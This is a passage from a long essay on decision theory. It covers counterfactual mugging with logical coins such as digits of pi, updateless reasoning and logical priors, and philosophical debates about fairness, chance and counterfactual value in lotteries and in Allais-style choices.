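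Nesov replied that the parity of 1 is connected to far more of what an agent knows than a remote digit of pi is, so the surgery is harder but not different in kind. But even simple cases are hard to specify. One reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone using school multiplication would add 30 and 8 and get 38, but a machine that multiplies in binary might never use 3 × 3 as a step. Nesov answered that we first have to say which 3 × 3 we mean, in which system. This makes the question clear, but it also means that Omega is considering an altered agent in a world with the usual arithmetic, rather than a world with different arithmetic.

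Dai also distinguished what a person would do if the digit *were* even from what they would do if someone *told* them it was. The second question has a definite answer, since Omega can run the person's program with that sentence as input. It also creates much less of a dilemma for an agent that can check the digit for itself. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the agent sees that Omega's statement is false, concludes that this must be the test, and agrees to pay, which wins the prize without losing any money. Before the digit is known, this policy has an expected value of $5,000, slightly more than paying every time. The dilemma returns only if Omega can also alter the agent's check so that an odd digit appears even.

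An agent in that position can't tell whether its calculation came out "even" because the digit is even or because Omega changed its code. Dai suggested that the agent should therefore act as though it didn't know. Abram Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) reports a similar argument from Scott Garrabrant, that you can't trust your own logic if someone could be spoofing it. These arguments extend the earlier worry about being a simulation to one's own arithmetic. Like that worry, they give a person a reason to pay that doesn't depend on caring about impossible worlds.

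### Writing a program that will know the answer

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) gave the strongest argument for continuing to care about worlds that logic rules out in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). His argument starts with an AI that has to write another program.

1. The program will face Omega's offer, based on the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute this digit, but the program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI keeps whatever the program wins or loses.
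2. The only thing that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so the AI has to supply just one bit.
3. Supplying that bit amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half values the bet at $4,950 and accepts it.

Suppose the program then runs, meets Omega, and proves that the digit is even. To the program, the request now looks like a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4, and it has to pay anyway. An AI that reasons the same way about its future self will want that self to pay too, however obvious the digit becomes. It seems the AI needs a "logical prior", a set of starting weights on mathematical possibilities, and must keep these weights forever. Slepnev found this startling but couldn't see how to avoid it.

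Slepnev had tried out an earlier form of the argument in the comments on Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). A reader objected to the second step, arguing that the program will be able to compute the digit and could let its answer depend on the result. Slepnev briefly thought this defeated the argument. But Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so the program can already infer the parity from the request, and a rule of paying on odd digits and refusing on even ones amounts to always refusing.

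In Demski's words, "dumb" agents don't want to become "smart" agents. An agent that proves more theorems over time, and drops each world it refutes, will end up making choices it would earlier have wanted to prevent. Demski's intuition in 2016 was to accept the conclusion and be updateless about logic too, since this does best by the standards of someone who doesn't yet know the answer. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, for several versions of updateless theory.

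Slepnev's argument is persuasive about what the AI should write, but it doesn't depend on anyone caring about an impossible world. When the AI writes the program, it doesn't yet know the digit's parity, and it wants money in whichever world turns out to be real. The program then only has to do what it was built to do. Slepnev drew a similar distinction in the comments, saying that logical priors are very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself. The argument doesn't help a person who has just checked the digit and whom nobody programmed, just as commitment didn't help the unprepared victim of the coin mugging.

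One reader was not worried about this gap. The reader argued that if an AI finds itself refusing to pay Omega, its designers made a foolish choice but were luckier than they deserved, which is good news. In the reader's view, the AI should still build its own successors to pay.

### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev's argument simplifies a problem by Dai, which has two parties and much larger stakes. In Dai's version, you wake up as an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega tells you that it computed the millionth digit of pi and used the result to decide what the universe could produce and who would control it. The digit was odd, and you check the calculation and get the same result.

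| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | The paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | A staple maximiser | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

A staple maximiser then asks you to hand over control. Before you knew the digit, it argues, you would have wanted a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other:

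- With the deal: ½ × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips
- Without it: ½ × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips

Before you knew the digit, the deal was ten billion times better for you, and it was equally good for the staple maximiser. Now that you know the digit, keeping the deal means making no paperclips when you could have made 10¹⁰.

One reader argued at first that you should keep control, because both parties know the digit and should bargain on that basis, which leaves the staple maximiser with nothing to offer. Dai asked what such an agent would do if, before it could compute the digit, Omega described the arrangement and offered to replace it with an agent that would give up control later. Accepting seems right. The reader then noticed that learning the digit lowers the expected number of paperclips whatever the digit turns out to be, which is strange, and no longer knew which decision was right.

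Dai thought real negotiations could raise the same problem. Suppose two people are building an AI together and have to decide how much weight it will give to each one's goals. If they fix the weights now, before they know facts that follow from the design, such as how efficiently the AI can serve each goal, the weights will probably look wrong later. They could instead let the AI work out a fair bargain when it knows more. But if the staple maximiser is right, they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do now.

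A commenter on Slepnev's post thought that you should hand over the universe, for reasons that have nothing to do with logic. Agents presumably play games like this in a vast number of universes, and in almost exactly half of them the roles are reversed. If you cooperate, staple maximisers who reason as you do will cooperate elsewhere, and they will make enormous numbers of real paperclips. The same would be true if Omega never mentioned pi and just offered one of two agents the choice. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* similarly suggests that in the digit mugging, Omega may somewhere have bet on the other parity of the same digit. If so, the case belongs with the photon and the distant duplicates, and anyone who cares about people because they exist can have a reason to pay.

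This reply doesn't work for every agent. An agent that dislikes each staple as much as it likes each paperclip gains nothing, because every swap that helps it has a reverse that harms it equally. The commenter also wondered what would happen if the agent wanted, instead of paperclips, pieces of paper saying that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Its goal would then involve the same fact that Omega used, and it is less obvious that some other universe contains the same game with the roles exchanged.

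It also matters how Omega picks its question. Another participant in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* would pay even when the fact is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, as long as Omega chose the question fairly. Omega might toss a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit would win the prize. Someone tested this with a case where Omega rewards you if a certain digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and picked those numbers because people have ten fingers. The participant would give the reward a probability of 0.3, even if the digit were an early one anybody could look up, provided they could verify that Omega had no other reason for its choice.

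By contrast, suppose that Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers a prize if they are true. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* pointed out that you should refuse, even if you couldn't have said beforehand that the statements were false. Such an Omega never pays anyone. When Omega chooses its question fairly, it could have chosen a different one, and a world where it did is logically consistent.

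### Caring about what cannot exist

The hardest case is a person who made no commitment, trusts their own arithmetic, and doesn't believe that Omega has made the opposite bet anywhere else. They would have a reason to pay only if a world with a different digit mattered to them for its own sake.

Stastny calls preferences about logically impossible worlds "nonsensical". If Omega asks for money because the trillionth digit of pi is even, there is no possible world where the digit is odd, and so none where Omega pays. It is natural to say that one wins here by keeping the $100, and that anyone who gives impossible worlds some weight from the start needs to justify doing so.

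Nesov later objected, in reply to Slepnev, that a prior over mathematical statements looks like a type error. A statement is part of our map, and the structures it describes may or may not exist. Someone who cares about physical worlds could perhaps extend that concern to abstract structures in general, but it makes no sense to care about the statements that describe them. This is a serious problem for treating a logical prior as a caring measure, because Dai's caring measure divides concern among worlds that are all real. If the digit is even, "the digit is odd" describes nothing that could receive a share of concern.

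We may still need impossible worlds to describe what people believe. The economist Barton Lipman, in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has a certain value, and otherwise contains $200. The digit doesn't have that value, so the box contains $200 in every consistent world, and a theory that uses only consistent worlds can't explain why a sensible person might take the $100. Lipman therefore includes an impossible world where the box is empty. We infer this world from the person's choices, just as we infer the probabilities they assign and how much they value money.

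Lipman's theory doesn't depend on what anyone would want on learning that they were in an impossible world. Suppose a person has to choose between three envelopes and learns that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. Lipman doubts that anyone has sensible preferences given that information. The person who takes the $100 does so because they don't know what is in the box, not because they worry about a counterpart whose box is empty. So impossible worlds can be indispensable for describing ignorance without anyone caring what happens in them, which supports Nesov and Stastny.

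When we imagine that the digit is odd, we easily picture a world that looks just like ours until Omega hands over the money. That is probably a possible world, in which Omega or its calculator has made a mistake. To picture the impossible one, we would have to know what else about mathematics is different. The philosopher Hartry Field, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, points out that we can say quite a lot about how things would be if a disputed axiom of set theory were false, because mathematicians know what would fail along with it. But if we suppose that there is no number 17, we have no idea what mathematics to use instead, so we can say nothing sensible about how things would be. Supposing that a digit of pi is different seems closer to supposing that there is no number 17.

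Someone willing to care about impossible worlds still has to decide where to stop. Dai asked what deal you would have made if you hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If you are bound now by a bargain you would have made without knowing the millionth digit of pi, it's hard to see why you wouldn't also be bound by one you would have made without knowing these simpler facts.

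For a machine, a natural cutoff is what its programmer didn't know, as one reader suggested. An AI could then be unsure of the millionth digit if the programmer was, but not of the first. A discussion under Slepnev's post reached the similar idea that perhaps a fact should count as a logical coin only if it is harder to establish than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would commit to paying if 1 = 1, because they could see in advance that they would lose.

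People have no programmer, and most learned to count long before they could make commitments. Stastny concludes that there may be no compelling reason to be updateless about the logical facts one starts out knowing. The successor argument still works despite this regress because someone in it is ignorant when the bet is made. Without such a person, we have no basis for choosing which earlier state of ignorance to reason from.

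### Building a logical prior

Some researchers tried to build a logical prior despite these doubts. Slepnev took the problem to a September 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and described the results in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013). Most of the ideas came from Slepnev and Paul Christiano. They wanted an agent that would pay in the mugging but would still calculate the digit if offered a straightforward bet.

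They decided to spread the weight over theories, which are sets of mathematical assumptions that might contain contradictions the agent's creators hadn't noticed. For example, one theory could add to ordinary arithmetic the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another could add the claim that it is odd, so one of the two must be inconsistent.

The first attempt built theories by adding statements one at a time, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. This can get stuck, since a statement and its negation may both produce a short contradiction. The second attempt scored each theory by how many randomly chosen consistency tests it passed, and counted A as implying B if the best theory containing both scored as well as the best one containing A. But arithmetic can't prove that it is consistent or that it isn't, and adding either statement gives a theory with a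 perfect score. Arithmetic would then imply both statements.

The third attempt worked. Within each theory, the agent samples valid proofs with a probability that depends on their length. To predict the result of a choice, it looks at proofs that start from that choice and end with an amount of money, and counts how often each amount comes up. It then averages over the theories. This gives usable answers even when a theory is inconsistent and so can in principle prove anything.

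The agent also has to choose a program to run, where earlier versions chose an answer to give. Suppose someone offers it a simple bet that wins $200 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd:

- Accept at once: ½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50
- Calculate, then accept only if the digit is even: ½ × $200 + ½ × $0 = $100

So the agent runs the program that calculates. In the mugging, calculating doesn't help, because Omega's request already reveals the parity. A program that pays is worth $4,950 and one that refuses is worth nothing, so the agent runs the one that pays.

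Someone who has no idea what a digit is can still be badly wrong about the odds, so the weights on the theories need some thought. Giving one half to each answer seems fair for a remote digit of pi, but suppose Omega asks about the first digit of some enormous number it has computed. In many naturally occurring collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones, and only about 39% of first digits are even. If Omega asks for $100 when the digit is even and would have paid $90 had it been odd, paying is worth −$5 with equal weights but about $16 with weights of 0.39 and 0.61.

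Demski agrees that a logical prior can't assign one half to everything. The version in *Naturalistic Logical Updates* also requires that if the agent supposes it has proved that exactly one of several statements is true, its probabilities for those statements add up to 1. Demski shows that a computable prior can meet this requirement. If a world has almost no chance of affecting any other, for example because nobody is simulating the people in it, an agent with such a prior should act there much like one that simply learns from its proofs. Its earlier ignorance would matter only in cases like Omega's. But Demski hadn't shown that the agent's beliefs settle into something coherent as it proves more theorems.

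### The shortest proof

A logical prior helps the agent decide, but Omega also needs a way to determine what the agent would have done if the digit had the other parity. A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post pointed out that this question looks undefined if the agent verifies the digit, because if the digit were odd, the agent would have found that it was odd. Slepnev welcomed the suggestion that when two conditionals both start from a false premise, the one with the shorter proof should count as "more true".

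Suppose the millionth digit is odd and the agent's program pays whenever Omega asks. To prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays", Omega only has to read the program. It can also prove "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", but only by computing a million digits, finding that the last one is odd, and deriving the statement from the contradiction. The first proof is far shorter, so Omega concludes that the agent would have paid and awards the prize.

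One critic asked what happens if the digit has a very short proof. The agent may then be unable to arrange a shorter proof that it pays, and penalising it for that seems unfair. Proof length may also be a poor guide to what an imperfect reasoner can see. The encyclopedia entry on impossible worlds raises this doubt about a related proposal by Mark Jago, on which a rational but limited person can treat it as possible that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but not that 0 = 1.

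A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* later worked through an exact model in which the agent can find short proofs, Omega can find medium ones, and settling the digit takes a long one. The agent pays, but partly out of ignorance, since it can't work out what would happen if it refused. An agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute. For all it can prove, Omega might have a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, and would then reward every agent, including those that refuse. Demski replied that the agent could make a reasonable guess, from experience or from what cryptographers believe, that the digit is hard to compute. That seems enough for a practical decision, though it falls short of the proof required in the model.

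Theories of this kind cannot ban impossible suppositions altogether. If an agent is a fixed program that will refuse, "this program pays" is false in the same way as a wrong claim about a digit of pi, yet the agent has to consider it in order to choose. Soares and Fallenstein explore two ways of doing this in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, one using graphs of how things depend on each other and the other using a search for proofs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they doubted whether it is even meaningful to ask what a contradictory statement would lead to. The later paper *Functional Decision Theory* is more optimistic. It calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" and points out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictions.

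This optimism is fairly easy to share about the agent's own choices. But as Demski notes, an agent can imagine itself acting differently without imagining pi being different, so it can accept the first kind of impossible supposition and still refuse Omega.

### A bargain with someone who doesn't know

In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Nesov suggested a way to give the impossible world some influence without caring about it directly. In the example, agent A knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd. It negotiates with a hypothetical agent B, which "knows" the digit is even, and with agent C, which doesn't know either way. A would be right to ignore B, which can't exist. But C can exist, and it has to take B seriously. If A wants an agreement with C, it has to respect C's concern for B.

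In Dai's problem, you would give up the universe to honour an agreement with someone who didn't know the millionth digit of pi and wanted the swap. This avoids the type error, because you care about a possible agent and what that agent thinks is at stake. It may also help with the regress, because Nesov doesn't think an agent needs one policy for every situation and would let it make many smaller agreements. It could then make an agreement with an agent that doesn't know the millionth digit, but refuse one with an agent that doesn't know that 1 + 1 = 2.

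Whether you should enter such an agreement depends on who the other party is. If they exist somewhere and face similar choices, you may both gain by cooperating, as when the roles are reversed in another universe. If they are your earlier self, the agreement is a commitment made before you learned the digit. But if they are only someone you might have been, you would be giving Omega $100 to honor an agreement that nobody made, and the other party would have been wrong to think that the prize was possible.

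## The view that what might have happened changes the value of what did

Someone can deny that the heads world has any value of its own and still care what would have happened there, because that can affect how good or bad things are in the actual world. Many people think this way about losing a draw. Someone who loses because the organiser preferred a friend has more to complain about than someone who loses fairly, even though both end up with nothing.

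In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. In one version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. The hospital can give it to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin. On Harsanyi's theory, all three options are equally good, since one patient lives and one dies in each. Many people think tossing the coin is better.

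Expected utility theory implies that tossing a fair coin to decide whom to save can't be better than both saving Ann outright and saving Bob outright. If saving Ann is worth *a* and saving Bob is worth *b*, the toss is worth ½*a* + ½*b*, and an average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

### Having had one's chance

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagines a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Benjamin gets her to put this in writing. He then loses the toss, and as she is about to give Abigail the treat, he produces the statement and demands another toss, since by her own account she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. The mother refuses because he has had his chance.

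Hammond's consequentialism, which requires an agent to treat the rest of a decision tree as a fresh problem, seems to support Benjamin. If we cut off the part of the tree where he would have won, his mother faces the same choice she did at the start, so she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody would ever get the treat.

Machina answers that a risk someone has borne is gone in the sense that they have used it up, much as a meal is gone once someone has eaten it. It doesn't follow that the risk has become irrelevant. The mother should judge what she can still do together with the toss that has already taken place. The philosophers Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, work out what a second toss would do to the overall chances:

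- Give Abigail the treat now: each child had a chance of ½.
- Toss again because Benjamin lost: Benjamin had ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail had ¼.

So the mother's reason for refusing the second toss is the same as her reason for making the first.

Bradley and Stefánsson also mention the simpler explanation that Abigail owns the treat once she has won it. If so, the story shows nothing about unrealised outcomes, because her claim comes from something that actually happened. We can set ownership aside by supposing that the mother tosses the coin without telling either child. Neither child has then won anything they could claim, but a rule of tossing again whenever Benjamin loses would still favour him.

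The mother loses nothing by following through, since she doesn't mind which child gets the treat. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a harder case with three people. The agent can give a good to the first person outright or toss a coin between the other two, but after a toss the winner gets slightly less. Before the toss, spreading the chances over two people may seem worth the small loss. After the toss, only one person can benefit whatever the agent does, and giving the good to the first person would avoid the loss. An agent who foresees changing its mind in this way has no reason to toss the coin.

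Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss has already benefited two people by giving each of them a chance, and that ignoring its result would destroy this benefit. On their view, acting on the result is therefore the best thing to do at the time, even for someone who gives no weight to earlier plans.

Tim Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that chances are benefits at all, but he explains how a later act could destroy an earlier chance without changing the past. A coin toss gives Ann a half chance of the kidney only if the hospital then acts on the result. If it doesn't, the coin still had a half chance of landing heads, but it turns out that Ann never had a half chance of the kidney.

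Omega's offer has the same structure. When the coin lands tails, only a person who pays turns out to have had a chance of the $10,000. Anyone who values having had that chance at more than $100 should pay, even though they know they lost and see no value in the heads world itself.

It is hard to see why having had a chance at the money would be worth so much. Ann and Bob both have a claim on the kidney, and the toss respects both claims, but nobody has a claim on Omega's money. Coming close to $10,000 could also make missing out on it more painful. For someone who feels this way, what would have happened on heads is a further reason to refuse to pay.

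Even Bradley and Stefánsson hold that some past chances stop being relevant. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or green in an unknown proportion. A bet on red has a known chance of one third, and some people prefer it for that reason. They then learn that the ball drawn is not green, so the chance of red could be anything from one third to one. Bradley and Stefánsson don't think these people gain anything lasting from having faced known odds. They think the bettors should reconsider which bet they prefer in light of the new information.

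### A puzzle about money

In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) connect Diamond's case with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In Allais's puzzle, someone draws one of a hundred tickets at random, and people make two separate choices about what the tickets will pay.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
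| First choice, safe | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| Second choice, safer | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

In experiments, people tend to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates separability, the principle that people should ignore any state of the world in which their options have the same result. Within each choice, both options have the same result for tickets 35–100. With that column covered, the two choices are identical, so a person should choose the same way in both.

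No way of valuing the money avoids the conflict. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a person places on an amount *x*, with *u*(£0) = 0. Taking the safe option in the first choice means that 34 × *u*(£2,400) is more than 33 × *u*(£2,500), but taking the risky option in the second means that it is less.

A common defence of these people is that they want to avoid regret. Winning nothing is worse if one could have had £2,400 for certain. Suppose that a person values money at face value but finds this kind of regret as bad as losing another £1,000:

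- First choice, risky: £2,409 on average, less £10 for a one per cent chance of regret, which leaves £2,399. The safe option is worth £2,400.
- Second choice, risky: £825 on average, with no guarantee to regret giving up. The safer option is worth £816.

This person chooses as most people do, and for an intelligible reason.

The defence works only if the person regrets giving up the guarantee. If they instead regretted missing £2,400 on the ticket actually drawn, they would regret drawing ticket 1 just as much in the second choice. The value of the risky option there would fall to £815, below that of the safer one, and they would play safe both times, as separability allows. Regret at giving up the guarantee is easier to understand if the person never learns which ticket was drawn. Someone who wins nothing in the second choice would probably have won nothing anyway, because 66 of the 67 losing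 tickets also lose under the safer option.

### Giving value to what would have happened

To allow for such preferences, Bradley and Stefánsson start from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. Jeffrey measured how desirable it is for a statement to be true by averaging over the ways it could be true, with each weighted by its probability given that the statement is true. Bradley and Stefánsson add statements about what would have happened. They can then compare two situations in which the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney:

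- Ann would have got the kidney on tails.
- Bob would have got the kidney on tails as well.

The same patient can get the kidney by a coin toss or by being given it outright, but an agent can find the outcome more desirable when it follows a toss. If saving a patient is worth 1, and it is worth another 0.1 that the other patient would have got the kidney had the coin landed the other way, then giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 1. The toss is worth the average of its two possible outcomes, ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 1.1 = 1.1.

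The same method explains the choices about tickets, since winning nothing can be less desirable when another choice would have guaranteed a prize. Bradley and Stefánsson consider it an advantage that they can treat both puzzles the same way. Lara Buchak's theory, by contrast, explains the choices about tickets by people's attitudes to risk. It can't explain why tossing a coin for the kidney would be better than giving it to either patient, because on her theory a gamble is never worth more than its best prize.

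The simplest version of Bradley and Stefánsson's model assumes that there is always one definite way things would have gone if something else had been true. Hájek argues against this assumption in *Contra Counterfactism*, using the question of exactly how many heads would come up if he tossed a coin a thousand times. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a more general version of their model avoids the assumption. The kidney case doesn't need it either, because the hospital's rule determines who would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails.

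Bradley and Stefánsson call the idea that only the actual world matters ethical actualism. Separability is a different principle, though it can seem to follow from ethical actualism. The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability on the ground that heads and tails can't both come up, so what we want in one case should not affect what we want in the other. John Broome thought this at least created a presumption in its favour. But someone might prefer that Bob get the kidney rather than Ann, and still care, after the coin has landed heads, who would have got it on tails. That person rejects ethical actualism but can accept separability, as long as their preference about tails is the same whoever gets the kidney on heads.

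Updateless agents, at least in the usual version, are like this person because they value each world separately. Machina's mother rejects this separability. She has no preference about who gets the treat on heads until she knows who gets it on tails, and then she wants the other child to get it. She and the updateless agent both care about what would have happened, but she would see no point in improving the heads world for its own sake.

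Critics often argue that people like the mother will do badly by their own standards when they face a series of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that this depends on whether such people value prospects only for the outcomes they may lead to. If they value having certain prospects for its own sake, we can't show they are irrational by pointing to how a series of choices turns out.

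### Describing the outcome more fully

Broome's own solution keeps expected utility theory and describes outcomes in more detail. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Bob gets the kidney because the hospital gave it to him" are different outcomes, and so are winning nothing and winning nothing with a lot of regret. If we list them separately, we can value them differently, and then neither Diamond's case nor the tickets example conflicts with the theory. Someone who thinks only the actual world counts can accept this, because they can treat the fairness and the regret as part of the actual world.

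The same method could justify any choice, and a theory that can do that gives no guidance. Suppose a person will always pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum, and a plum for an apple. They seem to be making a mistake, since they could keep swapping until they ran out of money. But we could say that an apple taken instead of a plum is a different outcome from an apple taken instead of a pear, and then their preferences no longer form a circle.

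Broome recognises the problem and treats two outcomes as distinct only if the difference between them makes it rational to value them differently. This rules out the fruit, but we have to decide which differences can matter before we can apply decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson object that calling an outcome fair also doesn't explain what made it fair. On their account, it was fair because Ann would have got the kidney on tails. They admit that this explanation is partial, since they don't try to say why such facts should matter morally or why people care about them.

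Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that fuller descriptions are not enough to save separability, because what would have happened can be evidence about what did. If a prize is in one of two boxes and you find that yours is empty, you know you would have won by opening the other. They prove that expected utility theory, as they formulate it, requires what happens and what would have happened to be independent of each other, but in this case they are not. They conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility. Their formulation is demanding because it applies to outcomes described in any amount of detail. They reply that limiting the theory to fully detailed outcomes would narrow their result without removing the problem.

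To apply Broome's rule to the mugging, we have to decide what belongs in a full description of the tails world. Once the coin has landed tails, a person who pays and a person who refuses differ by $100 and by what would have happened on heads. Either might feel regret or relief about this, and those feelings belong in the description. But if they feel nothing about it, someone who thinks the bare fact about heads is worth $100 needs to explain why it is rational to care about that fact, and can't appeal to unfairness, since there is none here.

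### If the winner was never in doubt

If a toss is fair because it gives both patients a chance, it matters whether they really had one. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the hospital opens an envelope that someone sealed last week with one patient's name inside. Or suppose it picks a digit of pi that nobody has yet computed, and gives the kidney to Ann if the digit is odd and to Bob if it is even.

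Henning uses a case like the envelope to argue that chances have no value of their own. You need rescuing, and the rescuer will either hold a fair lottery between you and someone else or save whoever's name is already on a piece of paper. You think the paper is equally likely to have your name or the other person's on it. Henning sees no reason for you to give up anything to get the lottery. Your prospects of survival are one half either way, and treating the lottery's chance as a further benefit would count the same thing twice. If you thought the name on the paper was even slightly more likely to be yours, you should hope the rescuer uses the paper.

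He compares chances to can openers. When several hungry people are waiting to hear who will get the only can of food, each has a reason to want an opener, but telling the losers that at least they got one would be a bad joke. In the same way, someone who has lost a fair lottery would gladly accept a new one with worse odds, even though this would mean they never really had an even chance in the first.

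This argument is persuasive about what a chance is worth to the person who has it. But the preference in Diamond's example belongs to whoever is giving out the kidney, and Machina's mother can value an even chance although Benjamin only wants the treat. Henning replies that such a preference still needs a reason, and he finds the usual reasons unconvincing.

One of these is Broome's, on which the hospital can't satisfy both Ann's and Bob's equal claims but can give each of them a chance as a kind of "surrogate satisfaction". If the coin is a quantum one and many-worlds is true, each patient gets more than a surrogate, because each gets the kidney in half of the branches by measure. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, similarly holds that an equal chance stands in for an equal claim, and thinks this can be a reason to prefer a deliberately set up lottery to a "natural" one. Broome thinks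 that a person has a complaint if winning was never possible for them, and by that standard using the digit of pi is unfair to whoever loses.

Others defend lotteries because they keep favouritism and prejudice out of the decision. The digit can do this too, and so can the envelope if whoever wrote the name was impartial. David Wasserman suggested in 1996 that people could use the number of stars in a newly discovered cluster, which is just as settled as a digit of pi. Equal odds also seem unnecessary for keeping prejudice out. Henning adapts an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in which the rescuer picks a random day of the year and saves the person whose birthday comes next. If Ann's birthday is a week before Bob's, she wins on about 98% of days, but prejudice can't affect the choice if the rescuer doesn't know their birthdays.

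A case from Henning makes this defence look incomplete. The rescuer tosses a coin that everyone reasonably believes is fair. Just before the rescue, scientists report that the coin was so heavily biased that the loser never really had a chance. The rescuer was perfectly impartial, yet many people will feel that the loser has been wronged. If the loser was wronged, it is hard to see how the digit could be fair, because it is completely biased.

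Otsuka (2017), in *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, thinks that nearly all lotteries are like this. On this view, the laws of physics almost certainly give an ordinary coin toss an objective chance of either zero or one of landing heads, and "one half" only reflects our ignorance. Albrecht and Phillips would disagree, since they trace the result of a hand toss to quantum events. Otsuka argues that equal chances still make things fairer when they only reflect ignorance, because each person gets something it is rational for them to value equally. If that is right, the envelope and the digit are as fair as the coin.

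Otsuka admits it is somewhat paradoxical that losing the knowledge of who will live could make things fairer. People also can't create this fairness on purpose, because rational valuing depends on assessing the best evidence available, not destroying it. By that reasoning, a hospital that already knew the digit could not make the draw fair by deleting its records. Bradley and Stefánsson set a related condition, that anyone using a coin toss for fairness must decide who gets the good on heads and who gets it on tails before learning how the coin landed.

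They define a chance as an objective probability, so on their account of why chances matter, the loser gets nothing from a deterministic coin or a digit of pi. *Counterfactual Desirability* suggests the less strict test of whether the loser would have won if things had gone differently. A deterministic coin passes because it could have landed the other way without contradiction. The envelope passes if the person who sealed it might just as easily have written the other name.

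Using a digit of pi fails, because in Bradley and Stefánsson's model no worlds correspond to a contradictory supposition, such as that the digit was different. The model therefore contains no fact about who would have got the kidney had the digit been different, so there is no such fact for anyone to value. As in Omega's case, the hospital could fix this by tossing a coin to decide which patient wins if the digit is odd and which if it is even, but it might as well allocate the kidney by the coin toss alone.

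## Whether chance and ignorance really differ

The kind of coin matters to someone who cares about other branches because they exist, but it may not matter to an updateless agent. One argument that the difference matters starts from an intuition about the end of the world.

### The doomsday device

A LessWrong contributor imagined a device that destroys the Earth on heads and does nothing on tails, where the coin toss is either a photon hitting a half-silvered mirror or the parity of a distant digit of pi. The contributor expected most people to choose the photon. If many-worlds is true, the photon is certain to leave the Earth intact in half of the branches, by measure. The digit is the same in every branch, so the Earth survives in all of them or none, and the contributor thought losing every branch was much more than twice as bad as losing half.

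Let survival in every branch be worth 1 and survival in none be worth 0. Suppose survival in half the branches is worth 0.8.

- Quantum coin: 0.8 for certain
- Logical coin: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

If value is proportional to the share of branches that survive, survival in half of them is worth 0.5 and the two coins are equally good. Preferring the quantum coin therefore depends on thinking that the first surviving branches matter more than later ones. Someone can have this preference without being certain of many-worlds. If they give many-worlds a probability of *e*, and otherwise expect a single random outcome, they value the quantum coin at 0.5 + 0.3*e*, which is above 0.5 unless *e* is zero.

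Another LessWrong post, *quantum versus logical bombs*, illustrates the difference with a choice between two triggers for a bomb. A supercomputer is about to calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, and the bomb will painlessly end all life unless the digit is 0. You can pay €5 to replace this with a quantum trigger that spares a tenth of the branches by measure. A strict total utilitarian, who adds up welfare and weights each branch by its measure, would refuse to pay and would accept €5 to make the opposite swap. The post predicts that most people would pay, then raises the question of what they would do if the quantum trigger spared only a twentieth of the branches, or a ten-thousandth.

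Where to stop depends on how quickly extra branches lose value. One simple formula raises the surviving share of branches to the power 0.322, which makes half of the branches worth 0.8. The digit's one-in-ten chance of saving everything is worth 0.1, the same as a guaranteed share of about one in 1,300 under this formula. Anyone who values branches this way should keep the digit if the quantum trigger would spare a smaller share than that.

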